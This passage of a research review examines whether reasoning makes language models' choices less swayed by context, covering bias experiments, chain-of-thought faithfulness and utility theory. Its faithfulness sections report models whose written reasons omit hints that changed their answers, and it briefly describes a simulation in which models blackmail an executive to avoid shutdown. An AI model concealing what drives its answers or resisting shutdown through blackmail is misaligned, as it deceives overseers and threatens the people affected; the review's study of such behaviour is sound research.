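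Models that answer such questions directly have plenty of room to improve. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, with reasoning turned off, which of two moral violations was worse. They used six sets of violations and presented every pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed a model's ranking, or the contradictions in it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In one set, it moved one kind of violation in Grok's ranking from worst to second-least bad. Averaging over all the sets gave four of the models a tidy ranking, but none of these matched the model's ranking from any individual set.

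### Six biases in business decisions

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Obada Kraishan tested whether reasoning weakens six biases that psychologists have found in people. The test used 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each bias:

- anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself
- framing
- loss aversion, in which a loss counts for more than an equal gain
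- escalation of commitment, in which past spending on a failing project leads to more spending
- availability, in which events that come to mind easily seem more likely
- confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence for what they already believe

Each scenario had a control version and a version designed to trigger the bias. The models answered each version ten times on a scale with 7 or 11 numbered options. If μ_C is the average answer to the control version and μ_T the average answer to the other one, the bias score is

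s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Suppose the average answer on an 11-point scale falls from 6 to 4 in a scenario where people's answers would rise. The signed score is −0.2, and its magnitude, which ignores direction, is 0.2.

The seven models came from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could run with reasoning on or off, which allowed a comparison within one model. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 always reason, so Kraishan compared them with conversational models from the same families. The reasoning models also ran with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on their reasoning, and the whole experiment took 12,350 calls. But the limits had little influence on how much most of the models reasoned, as these average token counts show:

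| Setting | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| Limit of 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| Limit of 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| Limit of 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

For GPT-5.1, the software that passed on the requests seems to have turned all three limits into the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the limits. They exceeded the lowest one in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively, and kept reasoning even when told not to. Only Claude's reasoning grew with the limit, and it always stayed far below the larger limits. Kraishan therefore related the bias scores to the number of tokens each model actually used.

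The reasoning models had a slightly higher bias magnitude than their counterparts in all four families, with differences from 0.015 in Qwen to 0.056 in GPT-5.1. The average difference was +0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074), which could easily be chance (p = .157). The lower end of that interval is a reduction of only 0.010, and typical magnitudes were between 0.25 and 0.30, so there is little room for a general benefit from reasoning in scenarios like these. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens.

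Only anchoring clearly went in the human direction, with an average score of +0.163. Framing clearly went the other way, averaging −0.336, about a third of the scale. Escalation of commitment, confirmation bias and loss aversion also had negative averages in all seven models, but five scenarios per bias were too few to establish a reversal.

Kraishan's reversed framing effect is surprising because all six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested shifted in the human direction. The difference could be due to the scenarios, which were not the same, or to the models, since Kraishan's were mostly newer than those in earlier studies with this benchmark, which had found human-like biases. A scoring error could also explain why every model went the same way, since the benchmark supplies the expected direction for each scenario and reverses some of the answer scales, and there were no human participants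 to check those directions against. The reversal appeared with and without reasoning, so reasoning can't have caused it.

### What the magnitude score can hide

Noise inflates the magnitude score because the score averages absolute shifts. Suppose a model has no bias, but its answers on an 11-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With ten answers to each version, chance alone produces an average magnitude of about 0.05, which is more than the difference of 0.031 between reasoning and conversational models. Reasoning can therefore raise or lower the score by making answers more or less variable, even if the bias stays the same. Noise doesn't inflate signed scores, which also showed no reliable difference between reasoning and conversational models in any family. However, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in signed scores.

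Kraishan treats any shift between two versions of a scenario as a bias because both are supposed to contain the same relevant information. But Kraishan also suggests that the shift on loss aversion, the largest of the six at −0.586, is what a risk-neutral chooser who maximised expected value would show. These claims conflict, because such a chooser would give the same answer to two versions with the same relevant information. If the versions differ in expected value, a model that calculates better gets a worse score, and some of the apparent failure of reasoning could be an improvement.

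GPT-5.1's reasoning was also short, averaging fewer than 120 tokens, or about a paragraph. The experiment shows what happens when the length of reasoning is left to the model, which is how most people use one, but not what several pages of deliberation would do.

Kraishan found that telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering may reduce anchoring. The instruction lowered the anchoring score in all five scenarios, by 0.015 on average (p = .057), which is only about a tenth of the anchoring effect. Kraishan contrasts this with reasoning, which had no detectable effect on anchoring, but an experiment with five scenarios could easily have missed an equally small benefit from reasoning.

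### Choosing for a vlog or a school essay

People often ask a model to make a judgment as part of a larger task, such as writing an article. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task changes the judgment. Five models compared 15 countries in pairs on six questions. Four were matters of opinion, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, had more objective answers. The models answered each question as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no stated task. They could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

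Changing the task altered many of the choices, far more than paraphrasing the prompt did. To check that reasoning was not the cause, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and told it to give only its choice. They compared its choices between each pair of tasks on each of the six questions. The choices differed significantly in 41 of the 60 comparisons without reasoning and only 22 with it, yet they conclude that reasoning amplifies the effects of context.

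The two statements rest on different measures. The conclusion fits the gap between Global North and Global South countries, which is the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones. A gap of 7.5 means that every northern country ranks above every southern one. The table gives Llama's own results, with the gaps averaged over the four opinion questions:

| Measure | Direct answer | After reasoning |
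|---|---|---|
| Significant differences, opinion questions | 27 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Significant differences, objective questions | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| North–South gap, no stated task | 3.35 | 2.68 |
| North–South gap, vlog script | 2.38 | 0.67 |
| Change in the gap | 0.97 | 2.01 |

Writing for a vlog moved the gap between northern and southern countries twice as far when Llama reasoned, although fewer comparisons were significant. Significance depends on noise as well as effect size, and reasoning made Llama's choices less stable when the two countries swapped places. The share of consistent answers fell from 87.7% to 81.6%, and the test discarded the inconsistent ones. The test also adds up shifts over 105 pairs of countries, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel. The gap doesn't measure changes in preference among the northern countries or among the southern ones. The results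 therefore support the claim that reasoning increased the effect of writing for a vlog on this regional lean, but not on Llama's country preferences in general.

Even that increase may not come from reasoning. In the reasoning version, Llama also had to write the vlog script, essay or article and say which country it preferred. In the direct version, the prompt mentioned the task only at the start, and Llama had to give only its choice. Writing in a vlogger's voice is a much stronger reminder of the task than reading that the task is to write a vlog.

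For the objective questions, the paper compares how much the gap varied between tasks without reasoning (a range of 0.14 positions) and after reasoning (0.4). But the 0.4 is an average over all five models, and Llama's gap after reasoning was 7.50 for every task, a range of zero. On life expectancy, the number of significant differences fell from 9 out of 10 to 2. Reasoning seems to have made Llama more consistent where there was a fact to recall, though the number fell almost as much, from 7 to 2, on the question of which country has more beautiful people.

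A second comparison supports amplification more clearly. Qwen3-30B chose between 50 outcomes, such as preventing one death in Europe, saving 100 bees or receiving $10,000. Trhlik and colleagues estimated a utility for each outcome under each task. After reasoning, 29 of the 50 outcomes moved by at least five ranks between tasks, compared with 20 when Qwen answered directly. With reasoning, the share of significant differences in rank also rose from 18.8% to 29.4%.

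The exchange rates between outcomes, which are ratios of their utilities, also became less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 1.36 times the lowest without reasoning and 2.33 times with it. (The paper gives the second figure as 2.47, which is again the average over five models.) Here both the number and the size of the shifts grew, although the prompts differed in the same way as before.

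Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since a writer could pick one country for a vlog and another for a school essay to suit the audience, but that justification is weaker when a model is weighing lives against money.

### A treat or a replacement

Shopping requests also contain context that need not change which product is better. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They used 100 kinds of product, from dish soap to watercolour paints, and showed each pair in both orders. A sentence before the question suggested that the shopper was buying either for pleasure or for a practical purpose. For example, it said that the shopper had finished a demanding project and felt like a treat, or was making an ordinary purchase.

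All 12 models chose the premium product more often after a pleasure cue than after a practical one, and on average more than twice as often. Sun and colleagues then turned on thinking in four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Thinking didn't reduce the cues' influence in any of them, and significantly increased it in the 8B and 14B models.

The two modes also differed in temperature. Without thinking, the models always gave their most probable answer, while with thinking they answered at a temperature of 0.6. This randomness could have made the measured effect of a cue larger or smaller. It lets a weak cue change some answers even when the most probable answer stays the same, but it also reduces the measured effect of a cue that would otherwise change the answer every time.

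It is also doubtful that ignoring the cues would be better, because a shopper who wants a replacement "without overpaying" has told the model something about what to buy. The payment cue gives the purest context effect, since the shopper keeps any unspent money whether they pay with a gift card or from a bank account. It had the smallest influence, raising the premium share by 36%, compared with 248% for the cue about a treat. The comparison of the two modes averages over all five kinds of cue, so it doesn't show whether thinking made models more sensitive to the payment cue or only to useful hints.

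Another result suggests that thinking helps models act on hints. One cue described the shopper as focused either on the experience of using the product or on completing the purchase. With thinking, all four Qwen models gave more weight to quality and less to price when the shopper was focused on the experience rather than the purchase, but not all of them did so without thinking. Reasoning similarly helped Qwen3-4B work out how a frightened or angry person would choose.

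### Does reasoning help only when there is something to calculate?

These results suggest why reasoning has a mixed record. A calculated value doesn't depend on the order or wording of the options. When there is nothing to calculate, a model has to rely on whatever reasons the prompt brings up, and those change with the context. Tak and colleagues and Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models follow expected value closely when the odds are stated. But when the models Buchanan and Foster tested had to trade return against risk, chain-of-thought mostly increased position bias.

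In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, many preference reversals remained even at the highest reasoning settings. This may be partly because some pairs of gambles had nearly equal expected values, so calculating them would not settle the choice. A model could work out both values correctly, find them about equal, and then choose the safer bet because it is more likely to pay.

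The scoring could count this behaviour as a reversal. The analysis treated prices within 25 cents of each other as tied and split the ties evenly. Suppose a model prices two bets at the same expected value and always chooses the safer one. In the notation used earlier, p = 1 and q = 0.5. Its inconsistency rate and the lower bound are then both 50%, and all the inconsistencies are in the usual human direction, even though the model has only broken a tie. Some of the reversals that remained at the highest settings may be ties broken in this way.

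Other pairs had a modest but real difference in expected value, and if the explanation is right, there should be few reversals on these after reasoning. The post's opening example has such a difference, although its author describes the two options as equal. One sales lead has an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job and the other has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,400 job, so they are worth $240 and $280 on average. A model that calculated these values for both answers would choose the second lead and also price it higher. If reasoning models still reverse on pairs like this, then having a calculable answer isn't enough to prevent reversals, because the model also has to use the calculation both when choosing and when pricing. The post gives only averages over near-equal and unequal pairs together, so it can't show how often this happened.

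*Incoherent Values?* (2026) more directly challenges the claim that reasoning helps only when a formula is available, because it found that reasoning helped without one. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ranging from worst to best. One series runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. They then compared every version with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. A better version should never be chosen less often than a worse one. On average, models met this standard in 59.5% of comparisons with a fixed alternative, even though they ranked the versions against each other with 97.3% accuracy.

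Reasoning generally raised the score. Scores with and without it differed by 2 to 33 percentage points across the six models tested both ways. Part of the improvement could come from decisiveness, since a model that always picks the alligator, or always picks the human, passes every time, while a model that picks each about half the time can fail because of a chance dip over 20 trials. Still, *Incoherent Values?* is evidence against the claim that reasoning helps only when there is something to calculate.

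*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports another improvement in judgments that have no calculable answer. After reinforcement learning on moral arguments, reversing the order of the options changed a model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous moral scenarios, down from 14.3%. But when the model read about the same conflict from each side, it agreed with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). Perhaps a one-sided story supplies reasons for that side, and practice in arguing doesn't prompt the model to look for the missing ones. Without any training, four well-chosen examples in the prompt cut the original model's order reversals to 2.1% and its agreement with the narrator to 26.8%.

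The table sets these results beside those from earlier experiments, roughly in order of how far a calculation can settle the answer:

| Effect | Task | Change in reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | Gambles with stated odds | Reasoning models instead of conversational ones | Smaller |
| Choice against price | Bets with equal or similar expected values | Lowest to highest setting | Smaller, but still common |
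| Position bias | Investments that trade return against risk | Instruction to reason first | Mostly larger |
| Six biases combined | Business scenarios | Reasoning on, or a related reasoning model | No reliable change |
| Writing task | Comparing outcomes such as lives and money | Up to 768 tokens before choosing | Larger |
| Shopping cue | Standard or premium product | Thinking turned on | Unchanged or larger |
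| Preference cycles | Better and worse outcomes against a fixed alternative | Reasoning turned on | Usually smaller |
| Order of options | Ambiguous moral choices | Training in moral argument | Smaller |

The last two rows rule out the strict version of the explanation, unless greater decisiveness accounts for both. A weaker version fits better, in which reasoning helps most reliably when it leads to the same intermediate result in every context. A calculation does this, and noticing that one outcome is a better version of another might too, but a model has no similar way to work out how much a treat is worth.

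Even the weaker version is hard to distinguish from the tendency of close choices to be easier to sway. Sun and colleagues found that their cues had the most influence when the model was nearly indifferent without them. Many judgments without a formula are also close, so context might affect them strongly for that reason alone. One result favours calculation over closeness as the explanation. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested were largely insensitive to order, even though the options in one of the three pairs were worth 33 and 32.64 on average. Because the models could calculate the values, a difference of about 1% seems to have been enough for them to choose consistently.

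No published experiment seems to have separately varied whether the answer can be calculated and how close the options are. Researchers could do this with the disease problem by raising the number of people the sure programme saves from 200 to 210, 250 and 300, while keeping the risky programme the same and using both the gain and the loss wording. If calculation is what matters, a risk-neutral reasoning model should stop showing a framing effect as soon as the number reaches 210. If closeness matters more, the effect should fade gradually as the gap grows, whether or not the model reasons. Matching choices without numbers, ranging from close to one-sided, would show whether reasoning also helps when one option is clearly better but nothing can be calculated.

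## Whether the written reasons cause the choice

Comparing a model's choices with and without reasoning shows whether reasoning changes them, but not whether the written reasons are responsible. Suppose a model writes that one camera is better than another in every way, then picks the better one. The comparison may have led to the choice. But the model may already have been heading for that camera and then produced an argument for it. Or it may have copied a pattern from its training text, in which people often choose this way and give such reasons. Each explanation could produce the same context effect, but they make different predictions:

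| Explanation | If researchers change the written reasons | Other prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: the reasons lead to the choice | The choice changes | The effect is weaker when the reasoning ignores the decoy or the wording |
| Justification: the choice comes first | The choice stays the same | The model's leaning before it reasons predicts its final choice |
| Imitation: the model copies how people choose | Either result is possible | The effect grows when the prompt describes people's choices |

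More than one of these possibilities can be true, since a model could copy people's reasons and then be influenced by them. Asking for an explanation, as Ge and colleagues did, isn't enough to tell which are true, because the model may explain after it has answered.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the best-known evidence for justification to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They added misleading cues to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their chains of thought.

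Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so the length of the reasoning doesn't show that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

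Young then tested 12 open reasoning models and found mention rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure, perhaps because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of a mention. The models were least likely to mention a hint about their own earlier answer (35.5%) and most likely to mention one about a stolen answer key (79.4%).

The results also depend on whether researchers read the model's reasoning or its final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The explanation a user sees can therefore leave out an influence that is explicit in the reasoning.

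But an unmentioned hint can still work through the reasoning. It might lead a model to recall one fact rather than another, and that fact might then decide the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured this by mixing questions and reasoning. Write p(x, c) for the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question x and reasoning c. Adding a hint turns the question into x_h and the reasoning into c_h. Then

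direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

effect through the reasoning = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The first difference, the direct effect, adds the hint but keeps the original reasoning. The second, the effect through the reasoning, removes the hint but keeps the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small conversational models on three sets of questions, with a hint that a professor favoured some answer. The effect through the reasoning was reliably above zero in all nine combinations of model and question set, even though the reasoning apparently didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was larger in some combinations and smaller in others.

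The main weakness is the automated check for mentions of the hint. It caught only 31% of the mentions that human judges identified, so some of the reasoning counted as not mentioning the hint probably did.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that reasoning that doesn't mention the professor is often just incomplete. When they sampled 16 responses to each question from Gemma 3 4B, at least one mentioned the professor nearly 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each response had an independent 14% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would include at least one mention 91% of the time, whatever the other responses were based on.

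### Stated reasons and the weights behind a choice

Hints are a special case, because most choices depend on features that the model is supposed to consider. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models can name the feature that mattered most. Four models, each with and without thinking, chose between two drugs, policies or software systems. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither was better on all four. The models gave their choice and then the most important attribute, as in "A. Safety."

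For each model, Freedman and Toni fitted an equation to its choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f.

Here d_f is A's level on attribute f minus B's, and β_f is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 1 and efficacy a weight of 1.5. If A is two levels safer and B is one level more effective, safety contributes 2 towards A and efficacy contributes 1.5 towards B. If the other attributes are tied and β₀ is zero, the equation predicts that the model will choose A, with safety as the main driver.

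On 100 new problems, the equations predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. Part of the mismatch came from near-ties. In the quarter of cases where the two strongest attributes were closest in strength, the named attribute differed from the inferred driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

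In a further test, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the inferred driver, and removed one attribute from the problem. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The named attribute often mattered, but it usually wasn't the best explanation of the choice. When one of the four attributes was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of answers, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

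The models named the attribute after choosing, so these results measure how well they report their reasons rather than whether those reasons affect their choices. The effect of thinking is more suggestive, because if models use their reasoning to choose, it should also help them report what mattered. Thinking raised the match between the named attribute and the one inferred to drive the choice for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B on all three topics. Their choices did not generally become more predictable, so a better-fitting equation doesn't explain the rise. The match fell for Ministral on all three topics, but that comparison used two differently trained versions of the model.

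In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in medical decisions. They asked models to estimate how likely a patient was to have a condition and, separately, to give a diagnosis. From the two answers, they worked out how much worse a missed illness would have to be than a false alarm to justify the model's diagnoses. All the models struggled to describe this trade-off accurately when asked.

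Justifications can also change to suit the choice. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) told GPT-4.1 that it was Peter, an attractive man earning $80,000, and asked it to choose between two women. One was very attractive and earned $70,000, and the other looked average and earned $90,000. The model chose the more attractive woman. When they replaced Peter with Kate and the two women with men, it chose the higher earner. Its stated reason was that Kate might value compatibility and financial stability, with no mention of her gender.

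In another example, the model answered that a self-driving car should swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not if swerving would hit two people. Its stated reason for the second answer was that the car would be actively harming people who were otherwise safe. That is also true when the car hits one person, so the stated reason can't explain why the answers differ, though the smaller number of lives saved might.

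These are single illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. The test is also hard to pass. A model asked to justify one choice has no record of what it would have chosen for Peter, and would have to predict its own behaviour in a situation nobody has described to it. Shafir and colleagues recognised that people can fail this test too.

### Copying what people do

The strongest evidence for imitation comes from an experiment in which people's choices carried no useful information. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, and told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B that the currencies traded one for one. In the first study, they also told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests a liking for Tenits. In the second, they said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which reveals almost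 nothing because anyone who treats the currencies as equal will take the larger amount. Other runs swapped the currencies' names.

The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the sure sum more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen, and this effect was about as large in the second study as in the first. The effect was weaker when following people's preference meant taking a sum worth less than the lottery. In the first study, 37.5% of runs followed that preference when the sure sum was 10, and 17.0% did when it was 5, half the lottery's value.

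Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as copying without logical inference. But GPT-4o's answers suggest that it made a bad inference, since in every run of the second study it wrote that people preferred the chosen currency. The model may have copied people because it misread their choices, in which case a mistaken reason led to its choice. The prompt's statement that people "tend to treat them differently" encouraged that misreading.

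A third study gave the models a description of an experiment on coin-flip bets. The models accepted fewer bets when the people in the experiment had avoided losses than when they had taken risks. Whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made no detectable difference. In a fourth study, the models read the abstract of a paper on loss aversion. GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.8 times as heavily as gains after reading that people weight them almost twice as heavily, and 1.04 times as heavily after reading that people show almost no loss aversion. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the models may have been following that instruction more than imitating people.

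All four studies put people's behaviour into the prompt. Most experiments on context effects don't, so any imitation there would have to come from training. In Bose's tests of gpt-oss-120B, naming the experiment was enough to produce a large framing effect, which shows that a prompt can trigger such learned behaviour. It is less clear that imitation explains effects that appear when the experiment isn't named. If models absorbed the decoy effect from ordinary text, it should appear before instruction tuning, but Itzhak and colleagues found little sign of that.

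### Writing the comparisons into the prompt

If written reasons steer choices, adding reasons to the prompt should change what a model chooses, even if they contain no new facts. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) came close to testing this. Four conversational models repeatedly chose between slot machines and saw what every machine in the group had paid. The machines always appeared in the same pairs or groups of three. The models then chose between machines from different groups, with no further feedback.

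Someone who remembers which machine won each comparison, rather than how much it paid, will do well at first but badly later, when the machines are paired differently. Suppose machine A pays about $18 and usually beats B, while C pays about $21 and usually loses to D. Choosing A over B is right, but choosing A over C because A usually won loses about $3 a turn.

One version of the prompt listed the payouts. The other also stated how the payouts in each round compared, which any reader could work out from the numbers. These are the averages over five tasks and four models:

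| | Payouts only | Payouts and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices within the original groups | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct choices in the final test | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Final choices of the machine that had usually won its comparisons | 69.8% | 82.9% |

A chooser who always took the better-paying machine would have picked the usual winner in about 69% of the final choices. Spelling out the comparisons made the models pick it much more often than that. This helped them in the original setting but hurt them when the machines were offered alongside new alternatives, as similar changes do in people.

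This is good evidence that comparisons in the text can steer a choice. A comparison with a decoy could work in the same way, although it doesn't show whether x is better than y. However, the researchers wrote the comparisons and told the models not to explain their choices. A model might give less weight to comparisons it writes itself, or write different ones. Hayes and colleagues also found early signs of the same bias inside a model without instruction tuning, so the comparisons seem to strengthen an existing tendency.

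The closest human parallel is a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler. They asked some students to analyse why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams before rating them. These students' ratings agreed less with experts' rankings than those of students who just tasted and rated the jams. Looking for reasons had changed their preferences, perhaps because the features that are easiest to put into words aren't always the ones that matter most. Both studies count against a strict version of justification, in which people or models produce reasons only after the choice is settled and the reasons don't affect it.

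### Editing and swapping the reasons

The most direct test changes a model's own reasoning and keeps the options the same. The simplest change is to delete the reasoning, but this can mislead. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that had to decide whether to intervene. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, partly because this disturbed the format. The study used neutral filler text as a control and found that the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest influence.

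Editing a model's written reasoning can test whether the reasons cause the choice only if the stated conclusion is removed first. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) changed only the direction words in a navigation model's reasoning, such as "turn left" to "turn right", and concluded that the reasoning drives the decision. But the description of the scene still supported turning left, so a model that turns right is following the stated conclusion despite the reasons for turning left.

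Training also affects how often a model follows the written reasons. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted arguments for the wrong action into 400 choices from simulated household tasks. The original model followed the bad argument 81.75% of the time, and a version trained to judge actions critically did so 28.25%.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, swapped reasoning between decisions. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They showed it the grid from one decision with the start of its reasoning from another, in which it had moved in a different direction, and made it answer at once. The model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the direction it had chosen in the decision the reasoning came from, and 13% to 17% to the direction it had originally chosen for the grid it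 was shown. The reasoning clearly affected the choice, but it may have described the wrong position on the grid, in which case the model was following false facts rather than reasons.

In the same experiment, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked the model for a move. The model's eventual move had an average probability of 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92% in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. The first half of the reasoning therefore can't be justification for a choice already made, but much of the second half may be.

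Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, come closest to testing this for context effects. They collected 40 exam questions on which a hint changed a small reasoning model's answer. For each question, they chose a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, supplied the first few sentences of that response's reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they supplied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The last sentences may just state the answer, but the earlier rise suggests that the hint had biased many small steps. They call this "nudged reasoning".

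In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. Differences in which kinds of sentence appeared in its reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in its decisions between candidates with names typical of Black women and those with names typical of White men. This analysis was correlational, and a model already leaning towards rejection might write different sentences without being influenced by them.

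In a simulation where models could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, removing sentences about self-preservation barely changed how often they did so. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Inserting sentences that the researchers wrote or borrowed from other responses usually had little effect, while sentences that the model itself had produced at that point could change the outcome greatly. If an edit has no effect, that may therefore be only because the new sentence didn't fit the response.

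There seems to be no published experiment that swaps reasons in a decoy or framing task. The disease problem would suit one well, because its reasons hold under both wordings. Researchers could collect a model's reasoning under each wording, cut it off before the conclusion, and combine it with either version of the question. If the sure programme normally gets 80% of choices under the gain wording and 40% under the loss wording, the pure forms of steering and justification predict these shares:

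| Wording shown | Reasoning written under | Steering | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | 80% | 80% |
| Gain | Loss | 40% | 80% |
| Loss | Gain | 80% | 40% |
| Loss | Loss | 40% | 40% |

Real results would probably fall in between, and the experiment would measure how much of the framing effect passes through the reasoning. A control with neutral filler of the same length would show how much comes from disturbing the format.

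However, a swap can't show why the model wrote those reasons. The gain wording might make the model favour the sure programme, and that leaning might lead it to write about the 200 people saved. To check this, researchers could keep one wording and have the model write many first sentences. They could measure its initial leaning by having it answer immediately, without reasoning. If it chose the sure programme more often after writing a first sentence about the 200 saved than after one about the 400 who die, the difference would have to come from the reasons, because the wording and the initial leaning would be the same.

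## Whether verbal deliberation approximates expected-utility maximisation

Written reasons can influence a model's choices, but those choices may not match those of an expected-utility maximiser. Expected-utility maximisation is a standard for the pattern of choices, not for how the model reaches them, so a model could meet it without calculating a utility or fail it after long and careful reasoning.

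### What the theorem guarantees

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers all gambles over some set of outcomes. A chooser's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a number u(x) for each outcome x such that the chooser likes gamble L at least as much as gamble M exactly when

Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x).

L(x) and M(x) are the probabilities of x under the two gambles.

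Utilities are derived from choices. Suppose the outcomes are $10, $20 and $30, and set u($10) = 0 and u($30) = 1. By continuity, some chance of $30, with $10 otherwise, is exactly as good as a certain $20. If that chance is 70%, then u($20) = 0.7. By independence, this gamble can replace $20 wherever $20 appears, so an even chance of $20 or $30 is as good as an 85% chance of $30. Every gamble can be reduced in this way to some chance of $30, which is its expected utility, and the chooser prefers the gamble with the larger chance.

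The theorem puts no condition on the process. If the only prizes are $100 and nothing, someone who always takes the likelier win maximises expected utility without multiplying anything. So "the model maximises expected utility" could mean any of four things:

- It calculates expected value when the question gives payoffs and odds.
- Its choices satisfy the axioms.
- One stable utility function fits its choices across different tasks.
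- It computes with such a function when it chooses.

A model can do the arithmetic on gambles without having consistent preferences about lives and money. Its choices can satisfy the axioms both when it writes news articles and when it writes vlogs, yet reflect different utilities in each. Even if one utility function fit all its choices, the network might not compute anything like that function. Tak and colleagues found that thinking improved scores on tests of the axioms. This supports only the claims that a model can do the arithmetic and that its choices satisfy the axioms, and it supports the second only as far as those narrow tests go.

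### Decisiveness is not coherence

Suppose a model chooses bet P over bet Q 60% of the time, but puts the higher price on P only 40% of the time. On the inconsistency measure from the choice-and-pricing experiment, its answers conflict in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of pairings. A second model that always chooses P but always prices it lower is fully consistent within each task, yet its answers conflict in every pairing.

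Greater decisiveness strengthens a model's existing tendencies, whether or not they are consistent with each other. If a model chose P 60% of the time and also priced it higher 60% of the time, its choices and prices would conflict in 48% of pairings, and becoming fully decisive would eliminate those conflicts. Buchanan and Foster found that chain-of-thought generally makes choices more decisive, so firmer answers after reasoning are not evidence that the answers are consistent.

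### The case for emerging utilities

*Utility Engineering* makes the main case that language models have utility functions. Its researchers asked 23 models to compare outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies between answers around a mean μ with variance σ², so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

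where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. This equation predicted choices better for larger models.

Larger models might just be more decisive about arbitrary preferences, so the researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Arbitrary preferences would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%, which rules them out. The low rate is weaker evidence about close choices, because many triples are easy to rank when the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact.

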